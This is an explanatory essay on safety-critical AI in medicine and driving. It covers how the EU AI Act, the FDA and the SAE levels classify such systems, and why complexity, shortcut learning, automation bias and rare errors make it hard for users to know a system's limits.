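# Safety-Critical AI and Its Users: Why the Limits of Diagnostic Tools and Driving Automation Are Hard to Understand

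## Which AI systems count as safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or misuse can cause death, injury or serious harm to health. Pacemakers, aircraft flight controls and the systems that shut down nuclear reactors are long-standing examples. Some software built by machine learning is now safety-critical too. In machine learning, a computer derives its rules from many examples, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals use such software to mark suspected tumours on scans and to warn staff that a patient may be getting worse, and carmakers use it in systems that steer cars.

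Most people who depend on safety-critical AI systems did not build them and have to judge from the outside when to trust the output. Every system has limits, which are conditions under which it doesn't perform well enough to rely on. Low sun can be a limit for a car's cameras, and so can a kind of patient who was missing from a diagnostic tool's training examples. Complexity may keep users from knowing these limits, as is commonly claimed, but a driver can also misjudge a car because the maker never disclosed a weakness or because the advertising hid it. Some drivers know the weakness and are looking at their phones anyway. How widely the claim about complexity applies also depends on which systems count as safety-critical, and engineers, lawmakers and medical regulators define that differently.

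### A definition by consequences

Engineers define safety-critical systems by the consequences of failure. In *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), the computer scientist John Knight gave the usual definition, which covers any system that could put lives at risk, cost a great deal of money or badly harm the environment if it failed. He also offered a looser test, by which a system is safety-critical "when we depend on it for our well being".

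Knight used the looser test to include systems that few people had considered dangerous. One is the telephone network, because people would die in a long outage of the 911 emergency line. Another is structural-analysis software, because engineers assume that its results are correct, and an error could lead to a defective structure. In 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned reactor licence-holders about two such programs, which had 150 reported errors. The commission did not know how the plants had used them in their safety analyses. Diagnostic AI is more like this software than like a pacemaker, because it causes harm when a professional believes a wrong result.

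Functional-safety standards, the engineering rules for systems that control hazards, replace the yes-or-no test with grades. Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, engineers grade a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. The last factor, called controllability, builds an assumption about the user into the design, because a hazard gets a lower grade if engineers expect drivers to avoid the harm.

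The older methods fit AI imperfectly. As Thomas (2017) explained in a Gresham College lecture, many of them come from chemical plants and oil refineries, where failure meant a corroded pipe or a stuck valve and designers tried to eliminate every point at which one broken part could bring down the whole system. A diagnostic model can run exactly as its makers built it and still give a wrong answer for a patient unlike those in its training data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count such wrong outputs as failures, along with loss of function, late responses and performance that drifts over time. The definition also has to include misuse, because people can be injured when a sound system is used outside the conditions it was designed for, even if no component malfunctions.

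"Safety-critical" describes the kind of harm a system's failure can cause, not the system's quality or importance. A defective pacemaker, even though it is unsafe, is as safety-critical as a good one. A payroll system matters a great deal to people waiting for their wages, but it isn't safety-critical, because a late payment is a different kind of harm from a missed tumour. "High-risk" is a legal term that covers a different set of systems.

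### Safety components in European law

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk because of the field it is used in. *High-risk AI systems*, a summary by the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the eight sensitive areas in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, border control and the courts. Software that ranks job applicants can therefore be high-risk even if it poses no physical danger.

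An AI system also counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act if it meets two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, which apply to lifts, toys, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union regulation in force since 27 July 2026, amended the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property.

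The purpose test depends on what the Act calls "intended purpose", meaning the task, users and conditions for which the maker says it designed the system. Makers set this purpose in their instructions, technical documents and sales material, so they have considerable control over the result. The failure test leaves them much less control. The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is efficiency, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. AI that schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome of a failure is a cold house or a bigger bill. Lane assistance in a car meets the failure test because it could steer the car into a collision, even if the maker presents it as a comfort feature.

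The failure test is very close to Knight's definition. European law differs from his definition in its requirement for outside assessment, which depends on how legislators wrote each product law. The details are unsettled. The European Commission's interpretation is not binding, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) leave the final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission published its drafts in May, before the July amendment. It has promised final versions by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide.

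Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to cars, because motor-vehicle law is listed in Section B of Annex I. These articles include the classification rule but not the duties on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight. The European Union intends to add equivalent requirements to vehicle law later. The software that drives a car can therefore be high-risk under the Act even though almost none of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to its maker. The July amendment moved machinery into Section B as well.

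For everyone else, the duties have not yet begun. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management. Until the new dates, even the Act's duty to supply instructions for use does not apply to these systems, though older product laws still do.

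### Medical devices

European law sorts medical devices by rising risk into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), put the Act's high-risk threshold at roughly Class IIa, the lowest class that requires approval by an independent assessor. His examples above the threshold were software that analyses scans for disease and AI that controls the dose in an infusion pump. Simple Class I devices, which makers certify themselves, fall below it. A revision that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would make device law the main rulebook for medical AI, much as vehicle law already is for cars.

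The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Most Class I devices reach the market without prior review. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need full approval. For software, though, whether it counts as a medical device at all often matters more than which class it falls in.

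In 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which helps clinicians decide what to do, from the legal definition of a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the four conditions for this exclusion in guidance issued in January 2026. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and laboratory results. It must offer recommendations to a health professional without directing their judgement. It must also let the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

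The last condition reflects a concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a March 2026 presentation by the FDA officials Faruq and Deoras, describes how this bias leads clinicians to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to fail to act because nothing prompted them (errors of omission). Urgency makes both worse because there is no time to consider anything else, so software for time-critical decisions remains a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply in full if the same tool predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

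American regulators base the legal status of software partly on whether its user can check it, and they expect makers to describe the basis for a recommendation in plain language, however complex the software is. If makers can do this, complexity alone does not prevent clinicians from checking the software. Whether such a description shows clinicians where a tool fails is an empirical question.

However, the FDA may choose not to regulate some safety-critical software, such as a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and recent history. The wrong antibiotic can kill someone with a serious infection. Some medical devices, on the other hand, are not safety-critical because their failure would do little harm.

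### Driving levels

SAE International, a standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. The current edition of its classification is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The levels are easiest to understand by asking who must watch the road.

| SAE level | What the automation does while it is on | Who must watch the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained steering or speed control | The driver |
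| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | All of the driving, under set conditions | The system, but a person must take over when it issues a request |
| 4 | All of the driving, under set conditions, including a safe stop if something goes wrong | The system |
| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a person could drive | The system |

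The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. The driver's job is entirely different at each, even though the two can feel the same on a clear motorway because both cars steer themselves. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking describes how SAE's public chart marks the division, with one colour for the levels that need human supervision and another for those that do not. Confusion persisted. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) reported that that year's revision was meant to make clear that Levels 0 to 2 are not autonomous. GlobalSpec noted that the revision also clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4, including the role of the "fallback-ready user", the person who must respond when a Level 3 system hands back control. It is understandable that car buyers miss these points if engineers needed a new edition to settle them.

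The levels describe how driving is divided between person and machine, not how dangerous a system is. A Level 2 car weighs as much and travels as fast as a Level 4 car, and a steering error in either can kill. SAE International also leaves pure warning systems out of the scheme, because a warning does not change the driver's role. But if a collision warning fails to sound when it should, that is still a safety-critical failure by Knight's test.

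### Hard cases

Many hospital alert systems are designed to detect sepsis, a runaway reaction to infection that can kill within hours. This software can count as safety-critical even though staff make every decision and may ignore an alert, because it can also miss a case. A nurse then has no alert to overrule, and staff who have come to depend on alerts may look less hard for sepsis themselves.

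False alarms also matter. A test's sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. Suppose a ward system covers 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have sepsis, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 patients with sepsis and misses four. It also flags 98 of the 980 patients who do not have sepsis, so only 16 of its 114 alerts, or about one in seven, are correct. A nurse who has learned this from experience will reasonably start to discount alerts, and sooner or later will discount a true one. Faruq and Deoras list software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm as a medical device, and such software also counts as safety-critical under the consequence test.

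A triage tool that only reorders a queue is safety-critical if waiting is dangerous, even though a doctor eventually sees every patient. A tool that reorders a queue for routine eye tests is not. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched all at once from manual to computer-aided dispatch, and as demand rose during the day the system became practically unusable. Knight judged that there was good reason to think the delays had led to deaths or injuries. European lawmakers evidently also saw the danger of delay, since Annex III of the AI Act covers systems for evaluating emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

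A general chatbot is harder to classify. It isn't marketed for diagnosis, but people ask it about chest pain, and an answer that suggests indigestion could keep someone with a heart attack at home. The FDA treats software that supports or gives recommendations to patients, rather than professionals, as meeting the definition of a device. But that definition depends on intended use, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant can say it never intended the assistant to diagnose. European law leaves a similar gap, because its failure test applies to components of regulated products and a chatbot on a website is usually not part of one. It is much easier to classify the chatbot by the consequences of its use. It is safety-critical when someone uses it to decide whether to call an ambulance, but not when the same person asks for a recipe. Users get no signal when they move from one kind of use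 to the other, which makes this perhaps the hardest case for any scheme based on what makers intend.

American law does not count a wellness app as a medical device if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with diagnosing or treating disease, so a step counter is excluded. But according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026), a claim on the label, a reference to a disease or a time-critical function can each bring a low-risk product under FDA oversight. Faruq and Deoras give a clear example of software that counts as a device, which analyses heart rate, breathing and perspiration from a wearable to tell whether the wearer is having a heart attack. Its errors are more dangerous than a wrong step count because a false all-clear may stop someone from seeking help.

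The last pair, a Level 2 driver-assistance feature and a Level 4 driverless taxi, are both safety-critical. The assisted car still has a driver, but that driver is a safeguard only if they are watching and know when to step in. The assisted car therefore depends on its user's understanding in a way that the taxi does not, so whether users can know the system's limits matters more there.

### Whether wellbeing widens the class

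Knight intended his phrase about depending on a system for our wellbeing to apply broadly. He argued that many systems that only carry information, such as private banking networks, should count as safety-critical because people can lose so much when someone breaks into them, even with no physical damage. The European Commission's draft is much narrower. It excludes reputational harm, purely financial loss and inconvenience, but includes harm to mental health, such as psychological trauma that significantly affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks.

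The scope of the Commission's draft, which includes mental harm but not financial harm, is the better one for studying what users understand. Financial harm deserves regulation, and the AI Act covers some of it through Annex III, but an applicant who is refused a loan has no chance to take over from the system, even if he or she knows its limits. Mental harm belongs in the class because it is harm to health, however it is caused. A chatbot that deepens a suicidal person's despair is as much a safety problem as one that misreads chest pain. The threshold remains vague, since distress comes in degrees and the draft defines it only by the word "significantly".

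### The users and what each needs to know

A user's mental model is their working idea of what a system does and when it will fail. It need not be technically accurate. Few drivers could explain how anti-lock brakes work, but most get by with the idea that they can brake hard and still steer. A poor mental model can lead people to overrely on a system, trusting it when it is not reliable enough, or to reject one that would have helped them.

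What users need to understand about a system depends on their job. The driver of a Level 2 car has to know that it needs constant supervision, and which roads, light conditions and obstacles the automation handles poorly. At Level 3 the driver can stop watching but must recognise a request to take over and be able to act on it in time. A clinician who reads an AI result needs to know which patients the makers tested the tool on, what it does not search for, and how often it misses disease or raises a false alarm. For example, a doctor who relies on a fracture detector to rule out a tumour in the same image has misunderstood the tool, even if it detects fractures accurately.

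Patients are users in two different positions. A patient who consults a chatbot or symptom checker at home is the only person checking the answer, usually without medical training, and most needs to know which symptoms require a doctor regardless of the software's answer. A patient whose hospital runs a sepsis alert may never learn that it exists, so the staff are the ones who need to understand it. A passenger in a driverless taxi is in a similar position to the hospital patient. The company that runs the fleet needs to know which weather conditions defeat the sensors. The passenger doesn't, but does need to know how to stop the car and reach a human being.

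A correct mental model does not guarantee safe use. One driver may hit a parked fire engine because they believe a Level 2 car will stop for it. Another may know that the car might not stop, but stop paying attention after an uneventful hour and hit the fire engine anyway. A better explanation of the car's limits would have done little for the second driver, who already understood them.

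## Theory: how complexity can hide a system's limits

A driver can come to believe, wrongly, that a Level 2 car will stop for a parked fire engine because of advertising or because the maker keeps quiet about the weakness. If the claim about complexity is right, even attentive drivers with an honest maker would struggle to form a correct belief, because the link between what the car meets on the road and what it does is too complex to learn.

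A system is complex if it has many parts, or if its outputs depend on its inputs in a complicated way. It is opaque to anyone who cannot see or follow how it works, so opacity also depends on the person. A sealed thermostat is simple but opaque to most of its users, and a large accounting program can be complex without being opaque to the team that wrote it.

### Three sources of opacity

In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave three reasons why people cannot follow an algorithm. A company or government may keep it secret. The person may lack the technical training to read it. Or the mathematics of machine learning, at the scale where it becomes useful, may not match the way people reason, so that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. One of her examples was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits but does not look for the features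 a person would describe, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop.

Only the mismatch with human reasoning comes from complexity. A contract could give a hospital access to a sepsis model that the vendor treats as a trade secret, and a course could teach a nurse what specificity means, but neither would make a large neural network readable. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) notes that such a network can contain millions of weighted parameters, far more than anyone can hold in mind, so a doctor who inspected one would learn nothing about its reasoning. Studying the training data would not help much either, because changing only the order of the examples can produce a substantially different model.

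But people can know a machine's limits without understanding how it works, as most drivers do with their brakes. Opacity keeps users from learning a system's limits only when they have no easier way to find them.

### A rule that nobody wrote down

When programmers write software by hand, they also write many of its limits. If a cruise control switches off below 30 km/h, that number is in the code, and the maker can copy it into the manual. A learned system has no such line of code. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes software that recognises tigers. It breaks each picture into edges, the transitions between light and dark, and after tens of thousands of pictures it has a set of mathematical relationships associated with the label "tiger". Nobody chose those relationships, so their exceptions are unknown until a test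 or an accident exposes one. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) adds that even developers often do not know which features of a situation their system is using.

Software written by hand can also confuse its users. Endsley, who studies how people work with machines, cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. An engineer could at least have looked up what those autopilots would do in a given mode, even if a pilot could not recall it in an emergency.

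### Irregular error boundaries

A system's error boundary separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. If lane-keeping fails whenever snow hides the road markings, a driver can learn that limit in one sentence. Cummings collected failures that are much harder to anticipate. Vision software could miss a motorcycle because it was lying on the ground after a crash, or a traffic sign because a branch covered part of it. One group of researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an algorithm classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Another group showed that changing a single pixel could make an algorithm mislabel a picture. Researchers searched for the last two failures deliberately, so these examples show how irregular a boundary can be, not how often cars misread signs in traffic.

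Such failures mislead people because they occur on tasks that people find easy. Most drivers recognize a stop sign half hidden by a branch without noticing the effort. If they judge what the car can detect by what they can see, they will expect it to have trouble in fog but not with a partly hidden sign.

A system's limits are even harder to learn when it fails only under certain combinations of conditions. Suppose a car's steering fails only when low sun, a wet road and faded markings occur together. A driver who has used it safely in each of these conditions on separate days has good reason to trust it, but would be wrong to trust it when all three occur at once. Ten such conditions, each either present or absent, give 2¹⁰ or 1,024 combinations, and no driver will try them all. If irregularity is the obstacle, people should predict a system's failures less well as its boundary becomes more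 irregular. Experimenters can test this by varying the boundary while keeping the system's accuracy the same.

Cummings attributed these failures to a lack of top-down reasoning, the use of context and expectation to fill in what the sensors miss. She thought machine learning would not acquire this ability in the foreseeable future. That forecast now looks wrong, since current models reason about context in many tasks. But her argument about brittleness does not depend on the forecast, because a more capable system can make fewer errors and still make them in unexpected situations.

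### Accidental cues

A model can also reach correct answers in a way its users would not guess. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained and tested neural networks to detect pneumonia on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A network could also identify the hospital system from the image alone, and was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai X-rays.

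Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helped a great deal in predicting disease. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A trivial program that ignored the lungs and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays.

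To find out whether networks would exploit this, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of those two hospitals, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When they made pneumonia roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the networks did better on new X-rays from the same two hospitals than networks trained with equal rates, but they did no better on X-rays from Indiana. A doctor using such a network would see an ordinary pneumonia score and couldn't tell from it how much was due to the patient's lungs and how much to the hospital's equipment.

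Researchers have found many other cues of this kind. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical ink on photographs of skin, left and right labels on X-rays, chest drains, and subtler signals that people cannot see. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on the drain will do better on patients who have already been diagnosed than on those who still need a diagnosis. According to *RoentMod* (2025), tubes and pacemakers can affect a model's prediction more than the disease does.

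Newer models still pick up such information, although they do not always depend on it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes a test of 20 pathology foundation models, large models that developers train on broad collections of tissue images and then adapt to many tasks. Several of them grouped images from 34 medical centres more by centre than by biology. The same review warns against assuming that a model uses everything it encodes. One model barely needed hospital information to detect disease. When a researcher removed most of that information from the model's output, the AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, but the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

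Accidental cues can also inflate the scores that users see. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave medical exam questions with pictures to 13 configurations of openly available models. The average score was 62.63% with everything provided, 53.96% without the picture, and 29.71% with only the list of possible answers. In 306 questions, the correct answer was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and accuracy dropped by 6.58 percentage points when the researchers removed that difference. Exam questions differ from real patients, and a model can legitimately get much of the answer from a written case history. Even so, a hospital that chose a model by its exam score would overestimate how well the model reads images and could not tell by how much.

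### Interacting parts and moving boundaries

Parts that work well separately can fail in combination. Suppose a car's camera software cannot clearly identify a pale shape ahead, and its radar software gives little weight to stationary objects so that the car does not brake for every bridge and sign. Each behaviour is reasonable on its own, but together they could cause the car to hit a stopped white lorry. A supplier that tested only the camera or only the radar would not find this limit.

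One part of a system can also hide a problem in another. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about chemical plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) noted that an automatic controller compensates for a developing fault, so operators see no trend until the fault is beyond control. Medical devices could behave in the same way. In *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues (2020) analysed an imagined infusion pump that measures a patient's blood sugar and adjusts the insulin automatically. If an infection made the patient less responsive to insulin, the pump could keep raising the dose while the bedside display showed normal blood sugar. To be safe, the pump would have to predict when it was going to lose control of the patient's blood sugar and alert a nurse before then.

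Updates create a different problem because they can change limits that users have already learned. Hatherley uses the term "update opacity" for cases where even experts cannot tell why a new version of a model gives a different answer from the old one for the same input. He imagines a doctor who enters a patient's details and receives one diagnosis, then enters matching details for another patient after an update and receives a different diagnosis, which is not necessarily better.

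An update that makes a system more accurate can still mislead its users. Hatherley discusses the compatibility score, which is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, the new one is right in 930, and the compatibility score is 95%. The new version then gets 855 of those 900 cases right, plus 75 of the 100 that the old version got wrong. Overall accuracy has risen by three percentage points, but there are now 45 errors in cases where users had learned from experience to trust the system.

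The boundary can also move without an update. A hospital may change its records software, or its neighbourhood may grow richer and bring in patients with different illnesses. If a celebrity announces a rare diagnosis, many more people may come in to ask about it. Hatherley gives these as examples of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. He also notes that developers often neglect to revise their documentation after an update, which is a failure to inform people and has little to do with complexity. But even a doctor who read a prompt, honest notice would still have to guess which patients were among the 45.

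### The person left to watch

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator also has to step in when something unusual happens. This takes more skill than normal operation, but the operator has had less practice because the machine does the routine work. She argued that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they remember little of what they hear in a classroom. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly cannot do this.

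Bainbridge's argument about checking is closest to the claim about complexity. A company installs a computer because the computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the company automated the decision because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should be good enough to overrule the computer. Bainbridge concluded that the operator's monitoring task was impossible.

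That claim is too strong for many diagnostic tools, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A doctor who overlooked a hairline fracture may confirm it at once when software marks the spot. The argument holds much better for the fractures the software does not mark, since the doctor then has nothing to check and must search the whole image again.

Endsley's paper updates Bainbridge's for AI and sets out five ironies. She argues that people understand a system less as it becomes more adaptive, that its limits and biases become harder to find as it becomes more capable, and that natural language makes its trustworthiness harder to judge. People usually decide how far to trust information by looking at its source, its age, and any noise or contradiction in it, but a chatbot's fluent paragraph lacks most of those signs.

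Endsley based these arguments on earlier research and ran no new experiment to test them. The arguments are compatible with AI making people safer overall, because a better system may cause much less harm in total even though its remaining errors are harder to foresee. But users have less chance to learn about those errors first-hand.

### Why experience teaches too little

Suppose a partially automated car makes one dangerous error per 50,000 miles on average, and its owner drives 12,000 miles a year. The owner should expect 12,000 ÷ 50,000 = 0.24 dangerous errors a year. If errors occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in a year is exp(−0.24), or about 79%. Over three years it is exp(−0.72), or about 49%, so about half of such owners would still have seen no dangerous errors.

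A year without trouble is also weak evidence that the car is safe. Suppose a driver thinks the car is equally likely to make one dangerous error per 50,000 miles or one per 500,000. The chance of a year without an error is 79% at the higher rate and 98% at the lower one, so such a year should raise the driver's confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only about 55%.

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If p is the chance of failure in a single trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce no failures 5% of the time. When p is small, the logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, so np is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3.

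If each mile counts as a trial, a clean year of 12,000 miles without an error rules out only error rates above one per 4,000 miles, which would be very poor performance. Ruling out rates above one per 50,000 miles takes 150,000 clean miles, or twelve and a half years of driving. No individual drives enough to measure the rate of rare fatal errors. Showing that a car makes fewer than one fatal error per 100 million miles would take 300 million miles without one, which is a year's driving for 25,000 owners. The miles also have to be comparable. If the maker changes the driving software every three months, the owner drives only about 3,000 miles with each version, and a clean record then rules out only rates above one per 1,000 miles.

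A further difficulty for clinicians is that they often don't find out when a result was wrong. A radiologist who follows up 300 of a tool's negative results and finds no missed tumour can conclude only that at most about 1% of its negatives are wrong, even if the tool has produced thousands of other results that nobody followed up.

This arithmetic applies to simple machines too, since their rare errors are also hard to learn about. Complexity can make it harder to learn from a failure once it happens. A driver whose brakes fade on a long descent can work out that other long descents are risky, but one whose car swerves on an ordinary bend may have no idea which other bends are dangerous.

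Makers are in a much better position than their customers to learn about the boundary. A million such cars would make about 240,000 dangerous errors a year, which a maker could record and study. It would then have to decide whether to tell drivers what it learned.

### The same result in different places

A diagnostic tool can have a limit that users miss even if it is perfectly simple. The chance that a positive result is right depends on the tool's sensitivity and specificity, but also on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease. It is the number of true positives divided by all positives:

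sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, for 10,000 patients at each prevalence. Two rows use the pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues found at Indiana and Mount Sinai.

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
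| 0.5% | 45 | 995 | 4% |
| 1.0% (Indiana) | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 5% | 450 | 950 | 32% |
| 34.2% (Mount Sinai) | 3,078 | 658 | 82% |

The tool and the screen are the same in every row. A doctor who moved from a clinic with 5% prevalence to one with 0.5% would see the same red box around the same kind of shadow, but it would be right about one time in 23 instead of one in three. Negative results become more reliable as prevalence falls. About one negative in 18 is wrong at 34.2% prevalence, compared with one in 1,800 at 0.5%.

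A paper test strip with the same sensitivity and specificity would produce the same table, so the algorithm's complexity cannot be the cause. Doctors can avoid this mistake if they know the prevalence among their own patients and do the calculation. But if a machine learning model relies on accidental cues, its sensitivity and specificity may change from one hospital to the next, and doctors who calculate correctly would still be using the wrong numbers.

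### Whether users need to know the mechanism

Some philosophers think the worry about opaque AI is misplaced, because users need to know how reliable a tool is, not how it works. Alex John London defends this view with examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and after half a century of lithium use, it is still uncertain why the drug stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would prevent breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London argues that if a hospital rejects a more accurate model for one that is easier to explain, it will miss some diagnoses that the more accurate model would have caught.

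Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma made a related case in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021). Their case rests on computational reliabilism, which Hatherley describes as the theory that a person is justified in believing a system's output if the system is reliable. Signs of reliability include sound design and testing, the use of established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by expert communities. When a doctor and a model disagree, this view suggests deferring to whichever is more reliable.

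The main reply is that a reliability figure holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. Hatherley points out that researchers can compare a doctor and a model across the whole population, one town, one ethnic group or the patients with one disease, and which of the two performs better may change each time. No rule settles which comparison should count for a particular patient. The comparison with aspirin is weaker here than it looks because, although people vary in how they respond to a drug, the tablet is the same at every hospital and its contents don't suddenly change. Sujan and colleagues add that a tool's accuracy doesn't predict what a clinician will do when it gives a wrong answer.

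London accepts much of this. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks on which researchers have validated it, and to require monitoring after release and tests on varied data. For example, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. These patients did die less often in the data, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. London concludes that the network was accurate about who dies under standard care but unsuitable for deciding who needs care. A user would need to know which of these tasks the network could do, but not its weights.

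The two sides therefore agree that users need to know a system's limits, but disagree about whether understanding its mechanism helps anyone find them. London seems to be right for most users. A doctor in Indiana would have gained more from a local test of the pneumonia network, and from the local prevalence of pneumonia, than from any account of the network's layers. The mechanism matters more to people who must judge how a system will perform in untested conditions. Accuracy figures from the original hospitals would not show that such networks can recognise which hospital an image came from. A buyer who has learned this from Zech and colleagues has a reason to distrust a network's score before trying it anywhere new.

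Explanations written for users fall somewhere in between. Hatherley doubts them because they only approximate a model's reasoning, and because some methods have produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximation can improve users' working understanding of a system and make clinicians more accurate when they use it. Each view could be right for some tools. A useful test would be whether an explanation helps users predict the system's errors better.

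### Rival explanations

If complexity causes misunderstanding, it should do so even when the maker is candid and users are alert and have strong reasons to be careful. People should understand a system with an irregular boundary less well than an equally accurate one with a simple boundary, and technical experts should struggle too. Other explanations lead to different expectations.

Sometimes the maker knows a limit and does not disclose it, which is the kind of secrecy Burrell describes. Disclosing the limit should then clear up most of the users' misunderstanding, which the maker's own engineers should never have had. If complexity is the cause, the engineers will also be unsure of the limits, and any honest list of them will be long, vague or incomplete.

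Marketing should lead people to overestimate a system, including people who have never used it. Endsley cites research suggesting that misleading names for AI systems make it harder for people to judge how much to trust them. Complexity alone would lead some users to expect too much and others too little. Still, overestimation is not decisive evidence of marketing's influence, because when errors are rare, most users have seen none, which also encourages too much trust. A better test is to change the product's name without changing the software. If beliefs change with the name, complexity did not cause the difference.

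If inattention is the cause, people should be able to describe the limit when asked but still fail to act on it. Lapses should become more common the longer they watch, even with a very simple system. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if little happens on it. Sujan and colleagues describe a study in which drivers received training and specific instruction about an automated car's limitations. Within a week, the drivers relied on the car and spent most of their time on their phones or reading. Ignorance of the limits does not explain this well, although the drivers may not have fully believed the warnings.

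Incentives can also lead people to take risks they understand. The nurses whom Sujan and colleagues studied sometimes gave a drug before a doctor had prescribed it, depending on how risky the drug was, how urgently the patient needed it and whether a doctor was free. They knew the rule and broke it to keep the ward running. A clinician with too many scans to read might likewise accept a tool's answers despite knowing the risk. If so, extra time or a reward for catching errors should change behaviour even if users learn nothing new about the system.

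Makers also have commercial incentives, which make it harder to separate complexity from the other causes of users' ignorance. Cummings described a race to be first to market in which companies presented driverless technology as more mature than it was, and she thought that engineers did not always realise how immature it was. A company cannot disclose a limit it has not found, and irregular limits are expensive to find. If it decides not to pay for the testing, its customers will not know about those limits, partly because the system is complex and partly because it was cheaper not to test.

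## What users are told and what they believe: product documents and surveys

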